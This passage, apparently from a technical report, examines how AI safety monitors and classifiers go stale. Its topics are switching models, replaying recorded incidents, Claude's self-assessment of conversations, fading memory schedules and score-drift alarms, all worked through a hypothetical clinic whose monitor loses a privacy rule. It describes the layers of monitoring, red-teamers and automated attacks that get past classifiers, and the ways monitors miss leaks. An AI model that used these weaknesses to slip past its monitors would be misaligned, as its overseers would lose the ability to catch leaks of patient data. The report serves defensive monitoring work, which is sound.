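OpenAI's six models used the same policies, but their scores ranged from 32.1% to 52.2%. A clinic that swapped one model for another would change its monitor's verdicts without editing its policy. Moving from Safety Reasoner to gpt-oss-safeguard-120b would turn correct verdicts into wrong ones on at least 5.9% of the cases OpenAI tested, the difference between the two scores. The figure could be as high as 52.2% if the two models were right on entirely different cases.

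A better model can also cause regressions, as with the malware detectors. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 2.7 points higher than the smaller one on the multi-policy test. If it corrected the smaller model's errors on 10% of the cases, it would also have introduced new errors on 7.3%. On ToxicChat, it scored slightly lower than the smaller model.

The clinics' privacy clause forbids sending records "outside the organisation". One model might count a contracted billing consultant as outside, and its replacement might count the same person as part of the organisation. Naming contractors in the clause would fix that ambiguity, but the clinics can't anticipate every phrase that a new model will read differently, so they need to run both models on the same cases before switching.

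A classifier trained from the policy doesn't change until someone rebuilds it. Rebuilding can bring in a new base model and a new generator whose examples may reflect a different reading of a clause. Sharma and colleagues built their prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then used Claude 3.5 Haiku and a new constitution for the improved version. Changing several parts at once is fine for developing a better system, but an operator who wants to know why a verdict changed should replace one part at a time.

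### Recorded incidents as a permanent test set

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of its models. Small probes read a model's internal activity, a second model reviews the first model's actions, and two further layers of automated investigation follow before people respond. To check this system, OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red-teamers try to get past the monitors.

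A recorded incident is a case where something went wrong, saved with everything the monitor would have seen and the verdict it should have given. After any change to the policy, the training data or the underlying model, the operator replays the case and checks the new verdict. For the clinics, the January email would be one such case, and replaying it would have caught the loss of the privacy rule in June.

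Companies need good records to build such a set. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses incidents. It came with six reports from the previous six months.

The clinics should keep the test incidents out of the training data and any examples in the policy. Otherwise, a monitor could pass by recognising the January email while missing similar ones. Even then, a set as small as a year's 24 leaks gives limited assurance. The set also contains only incidents that somebody noticed, so OpenAI's other checks matter too. Simulated attacks add variety, and audits can find wrongful blocks, which rarely get recorded as incidents.

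Automation is making it practical to repeat some of these tests for each version. Anthropic ran an automated red-teaming system against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using eight questions from its bounty programme. The system matched or beat the best human attack on all 24 combinations of question and classifier. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

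The record of an incident should be permanent, but its verdict should be open to revision. In February, the clinics would have saved some converter calls with the verdict "block". If those verdicts remain, a monitor that correctly allows the patched converter will fail the test, and someone may restore the deleted clause to make it pass.

Each test case should therefore list the clauses that determine its verdict. When the security team deletes the converter clause, they can find every case that depends on it and decide what to do:

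- An ordinary converter call changes to "allow". Keeping it in the set shows whether the monitor has really dropped the old rule.
- A patient's chart sent outside through the converter stays "block", because the privacy clause still applies.
- The doctored document that exploited the flaw needs a decision from the security team. It can no longer take over the server, but they may still want to know that someone tried.

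OpenAI ran into this when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its 2022 moderation dataset. Its rules had changed since people labelled the data, so it adapted one current policy for the test. That is reasonable for comparing models on old labels, but an operator checking a monitor before release should update the labels instead. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes more generally that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

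### Using a model's self-assessments to check other classifiers

Recorded incidents cover only the kinds of failure that someone has noticed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of cases at Anthropic. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and why it reached that assessment. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

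On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. Since June, self-assessment has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

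One use of self-assessment is to find where it disagrees with a classifier. If it flags a conversation that the classifier allowed, reviewers can check the conversation and add a confirmed miss to the training data or the test set. Disagreements in the other direction could help find outdated fixes. If a classifier keeps blocking converter calls that self-assessment rates as harmless, someone should check whether the rule still applies.

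The clinics couldn't review every disagreement. At a 1% false positive rate, they would get about 2,200 false flags a month alongside two attempted leaks, so they would have to depend on the priority scores.

Self-assessment can also become outdated. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, Claude learns self-assessment from a stronger model that has read the full safety rules, and inherits that model's blind spots. Claude would presumably also inherit rules that Anthropic later changed. Operators can add some exceptions to the instruction itself, for example to permit authorised security research on a named system, which works like editing a policy.

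The same article reports that, at a 1% false positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. Because the model that holds the conversation also assesses it, each new Claude model changes the monitor. Anthropic would need to rerun its saved cases at each release, even if the rules and the instruction stayed the same.

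## Memory stores that fade entries on a fixed timetable

Some memory systems for AI agents use a decay schedule, which lowers each entry's weight as it ages. Once the weight is low, the system ranks the entry below others or stops using it. Nobody has to remember to delete old entries, as they would with clauses in a written policy. Designers usually set the rate of decay by hand, often as a half-life, the time the weight takes to fall by half.

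The memory systems in this section store conversations or an agent's own experience. None of them is a monitor, so their test results apply to monitors only by analogy.

### How the schedules work

Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes software for running an agent over weeks or months. Each stored fact starts with a confidence $c_0$, and after $t$ days its confidence is

$$c_t=c_0\cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

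The half-life $h$ is 30 days by default. Springdrift calculates a fact's faded confidence whenever it reads the fact and never changes the stored record, so an operator can bring back faded facts by choosing a longer half-life. Brady ran one copy of the system for 23 days. Even a fact from the first day would have kept 59% of its confidence at the end, so the trial couldn't show what happens when facts fade completely.

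Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, make the rate depend on how important an entry seems. Importance $I$ is a weighted sum of the entry's relevance to recent context, how often the agent uses it, and how new it is. After $t$ days, the entry's strength is

$$v(t)=v(0)\,e^{-\lambda t^{b}},\qquad \lambda=0.1\,e^{-\mu I}$$

where $\mu$ sets how much importance slows the fading. Entries with an importance of at least 0.7 move to a long-term layer, where $b=0.8$, and those below 0.3 move to a short-term layer, where $b=1.2$. With an importance of zero, the half-life is about 11 days in the long-term layer and 5 days in the short-term one. Each use strengthens an entry. FadeMem deletes entries that become too weak or go unused for too long.

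Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, count conversation turns instead of days. If the system last retrieved a fact $n$ turns ago and has retrieved it $k$ times in all, its weight is

$$w=e^{-\lambda n},\qquad \lambda=\lambda_0\,e^{-0.15k}$$

The base rate $\lambda_0$ is 0.69 for passing states, 0.05 for facts about current matters, and 0 for core facts, such as who the user is, so core facts never fade. Each retrieval resets a fact's weight to 1 and slows later fading. When the weight falls below 0.1, the system moves the fact from its working store to an archive. A fact about current matters reaches the archive after 46 turns if it is never retrieved, or 206 turns after its tenth retrieval if it isn't retrieved again.

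A model's weights can follow a decay schedule too. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, introduced online EWC, a version of elastic weight consolidation that keeps one running total of each weight's importance. At update $i$, the total becomes

$$F^*_i=\gamma F^*_{i-1}+F_i$$

where $F_i$ is the importance measured on the new task and $\gamma$ is less than 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, importance from before a series of 20 updates falls to $0.9^{20}$, or 12% of its original value. Schwarz and colleagues see this as a benefit. A network has a fixed capacity, so it must forget some old tasks to make room for new ones, and they want that to happen gradually and under control.

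Online EWC reduces protection at each update, so protection fades faster when the operator updates more often. If the clinics updated their monitor weekly, protection for the privacy rule would fall to 12% in about five months. If a run of incidents led them to update every working day, the same drop would take about one month.

### One half-life for two kinds of correction

Suppose the clinics have one constraint that they need once a year and one fix that becomes wrong after 30 days. The table shows how much of its original weight each entry keeps.

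| Half-life | Constraint after 365 days, when the clinics need it | Fix on day 30, when it becomes wrong | Fix on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.02% | 50% | 25% |
| 90 days | 6% | 79% | 63% |
| 365 days | 50% | 94% | 89% |

With a 30-day half-life, the constraint has almost no weight left by the time it applies. With a 365-day half-life, the constraint keeps half its weight, but the outdated fix still has 89% of its own a month after it became wrong. A 90-day half-life fades the constraint too much and the outdated fix too little.

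A different decay curve wouldn't change which entry lapses first. The privacy rule dates from January and the converter block from February. If both start with the same weight and the schedule depends only on age, the privacy rule will always have the lower weight and lapse first.

With a 30-day half-life and a cutoff at 10% of the original weight, every correction lasts about 100 days. It is a coincidence that the converter block would lapse only about ten days after the vendor's patch. The monitor would have blocked a safe tool for three months if the vendor had taken a week to patch it, and allowed a dangerous one for nearly three months if the patch had taken six months.

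Designers can tune the half-life on data, but the result depends on the data they use. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) settled on about 29 days for a memory of activity on 13,127 software issues. They suggest that the best half-life follows the rhythm of the domain. A monitor's corrections have no common rhythm, because one depends on a vendor's release schedule and another on privacy law. Since the issue data covered only three months, the tuning also couldn't have shown the value of an entry that matters once a year.

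Age may also be a poor guide to importance. Kerestecioglu and colleagues tested which signals separate substantive remarks from filler in computer-generated chats. Recency scored 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, while the length of the remark scored 0.77.

Anyone who can sort corrections into constraints and fixes has no reason to let the constraints fade at all, though separate half-lives for the two groups would work better than a single one.

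### Why renewal on use protects the wrong rules

FadeMem and the two-tier store both renew an entry when the system uses it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that does the same, but does not test it. The framework counts time from an entry's last successful retrieval, and the system deletes or archives entries that have gone unused for too long. This approach assumes that useful entries get used, which is reasonable for an assistant that remembers a user's hobbies, but a monitor's most important rules may hardly ever apply.

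The converter block applies 200 times a day, before and after the patch. Suppose the clinics used the two-tier store's settings for current matters and counted each action as a turn. After 200 retrievals, the block's decay rate would be so low that it would take

$$46\times e^{0.15\times 200}\approx 4.9\times 10^{14}$$

further actions to reach the archive, or nearly 200 million years at the clinics' pace. A privacy rule that nobody had retrieved would get there in 46 actions, which takes about two minutes of a working day. Nobody would choose these settings for a monitor, but slower ones would still favour the converter block.

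FadeMem would favour it too. The privacy rule is old, rarely used and usually unrelated to recent actions, so it would score low on all three parts of importance. The formula has no term for how much harm a mistake would do.

Online EWC also renews a behaviour's importance when the behaviour appears in new data, by adding to its running total. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a behaviour that contributes equally to each of 20 updates ends with 8.8 times the importance it gained from one update. A behaviour that contributed the same amount once, just before those updates, ends with 0.12 times that amount.

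A constraint might even fade because it works. If the agent attempts two leaks a month, a rule with a 30-day half-life falls to about 71% of its weight between attempts, and each blocked attempt renews it. But staff whose requests keep failing may stop asking the agent to send records outside. If attempts then drop to one a year, the rule will have 0.02% of its weight left at the next one, and the leak may go through. This is an inference from the formulas, and none of these papers tested it.

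Whether a rule fades also depends on what counts as using it. If the monitor retrieves the privacy rule whenever an email mentions a patient, harmless emails will keep the rule from fading. But a search that broad would also renew outdated rules.

The clinics could replay the January case every week to keep the rule in use. They would have to leave out the converter cases, so somebody would still need to know which corrections should last. If the clinics tested every correction on the live system, they would renew all the outdated ones. Edogun and colleagues point out that reading their memory changes it, so they tested on read-only copies.

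### What happened when researchers tested fading

When Edogun and colleagues used the decay weight to rank search results, answer reachability (roughly, whether the search returns what an answer needs) fell by 5.3 points, so they turned the weighting off. They didn't test its effect on answers with the paired comparison they used elsewhere, in which both versions answer the same questions.

On four of the five question types in LoCoMo, a set of long synthetic conversations, their finished system answered 71.4% of questions correctly, compared with 64.6% for a plain search of the transcript. But the system searches the archive along with the working store for every question, and its ranking doesn't use the decay weight, so the result provides little evidence about whether fading helps.

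In their survey *Toward Efficient Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that forgetting curves limit memory size and speed up retrieval but substantially reduce task performance. They warn that fixed rules may remove memories that are rare but critical. For the drop in performance, they cite experiments in *A-MEM*, where Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) compared their own memory system on LoCoMo with several others, including MemoryBank, which uses a forgetting curve. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, on questions that can be answered from a single conversation session.

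| System | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Tokens per question with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 25.0 | 28.0 | 9.1 | 16,910 |
| MemoryBank | 5.0 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 432 |
| ReadAgent, which stores summaries | 9.2 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 643 |
| A-MEM | 27.0 | 32.9 | 18.2 | 2,520 |

MemoryBank did very badly with the two larger models, but Xu and colleagues compared whole systems and never tested MemoryBank without its forgetting curve. MemoryBank also gave the model far less text than most of the other systems did, and ReadAgent, which supplied a similarly small amount, also scored poorly. With the small Qwen model, MemoryBank scored higher than giving the model the whole conversation. The survey's warning is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish that forgetting curves cause the drop.

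FadeMem's results are more favourable. After 30 simulated days, it kept 82.1% of critical facts while using 55% of the storage. Mem0, a popular memory system, kept 78.4% while using 100% of the storage. On LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, FadeMem had an F1 score of 29.43, compared with 28.37 for Mem0.

Wei and colleagues also tested the system with other parts removed, and without the step that merges related memories, the LoCoMo score fell to 13.63. They didn't report a version with everything except decay, so the gains may come from merging and from resolving conflicts. In a month, FadeMem lost nearly 18% of the critical facts, which included users' preferences and constraints. The other systems in the test lost more, but at FadeMem's rate the clinics would lose about nine of their 50 corrections.

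Kerestecioglu and colleagues also report a large gain on the software issues. Their system shrank the store by 58% and reached 97.2% retention precision, compared with 75.4% for keeping everything. Retention precision reflects how well a system keeps the events that later activity refers to. They credit most of the improvement to removing duplicates.

Never retiring entries has a drawback too. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) tested A-MEM, which has no mechanism for forgetting entries or marking them as replaced. A-MEM had the highest hit rate for relevant memories of any system in the comparison (87.6%), but also the highest rate of stale results (30.4%). This is evidence that memory stores need to remove old entries, but not that a timetable is better than other ways of removing them.

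### Exemptions, archives, end dates and reviews

The simplest way to protect the privacy rule is to exempt it from fading. Edogun and colleagues do this for core facts, and they describe the exemption as a policy choice, not a result of measurements. In Springdrift, the operator writes lasting norms in a file outside the fading store, which the agent can't change while it runs. The privacy officer could put the January rule in such a file. If the security team put the converter block there too, it would stay until someone removed it, so permanent entries still need owners.

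An archive makes a mistaken removal reversible. But if the privacy rule is in the archive, a leak looks like an ordinary email, and nothing prompts the monitor to search further. Edogun and colleagues at first searched their archive only when the working store returned nothing convincing, and found that this check never usefully triggered. Searching the archive for every action would find the privacy rule, but also the converter block. An archive is therefore most useful to the people who review and restore rules.

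The archive should keep the full text. Kerestecioglu and colleagues let memories shrink in stages, from a full record to a summary, then a gist, then a "tombstone" that records only that the memory existed. A monitor couldn't work out which emails to block from a gist such as "be careful with patient data". In one of their tests on personal chats, merging similar remarks into summaries cut the accuracy of answers from 78.4% to 48.4%.

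Validity dates work better for the converter. The two-tier store gives facts validity dates, and when a new fact replaces an old one, it marks the old one invalid but keeps the record. The clinics could record that the converter block applies from a day in February and leave the end date blank until they install the patch. The block would have its full weight until then and none afterward, which no half-life can reproduce. Auditors could also look up which rules applied on the day of a disputed block.

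A correction's owner should set its end date, because a monitor that relied on a language model to resolve conflicts between memories could retire the privacy rule by mistake. FadeMem uses a language model to compare each new memory with similar old ones and decide how to handle any conflict. The model chose the right approach for 87.1% of updates but only 66.2% of contradictions.

If nobody knows when a correction will expire, a timer can prompt a review instead of lowering the correction's weight. The correction then stays fully in force until its owner decides whether to keep it. If the clinics reviewed the converter block once a month and the patch arrived at a random point between reviews, the monitor would wrongly block about 2,200 calls on average before the next review. With quarterly reviews, it would block about 6,600. Acting on the vendor's notice would be faster than either schedule.

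Reviews needn't take much time. If ten of the clinics' 50 corrections are temporary and get a monthly review, and the other 40 get a yearly one, that makes 160 reviews a year, or about three a week. If an owner misses a review, the correction should stay in force and the reminder should go to someone else.

### Drift alarms

A review could also start when the monitor's behaviour changes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that needs no labels. It compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

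$$D=\max_s\left|F_{\text{recent}}(s)-F_{\text{earlier}}(s)\right|$$

Here $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. If the largest gap between the two curves exceeds a threshold, the alarm goes off.

Leong tested four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, with five kinds of change. Each of the 800 runs began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 from another collection, such as jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm went off after the switch but not on a matching stream without one. The remaining runs failed because of false alarms rather than missed switches. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

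This was a fairly easy test, because the new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones were all harmless. Leong stresses that the test measures whether the alarm detects an artificial change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

Varied but harmless traffic can also trigger the alarm. One classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic came from several sources, including creative writing and code. Resetting the threshold on similar mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The clinics should therefore set their threshold using their own mix of scheduling, billing and correspondence.

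Even a well-calibrated alarm can't show whether a rule is outdated. Photographs of charts may change the scores while the privacy rule stays right, and the vendor's patch makes the converter block outdated without changing $D$.

The alarm is also poor at detecting changes in small parts of the traffic. Converter calls are 2% of the clinics' actions, so even if all their scores changed, the gap between the true distributions would be at most 0.02. In a window of 100 actions, a single leak can move the gap by at most 0.01. In one of Leong's simulations, about a fifth of the traffic had to change before the alarm caught at least 80% of cases. A method that adds up small deviations over time reached that detection rate when only 4% of the traffic changed, the lowest share tested, but two runs gave conflicting results on how often it raises false alarms with mixed traffic.

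An alarm can still tell the clinics when to review a few recent cases for each correction.
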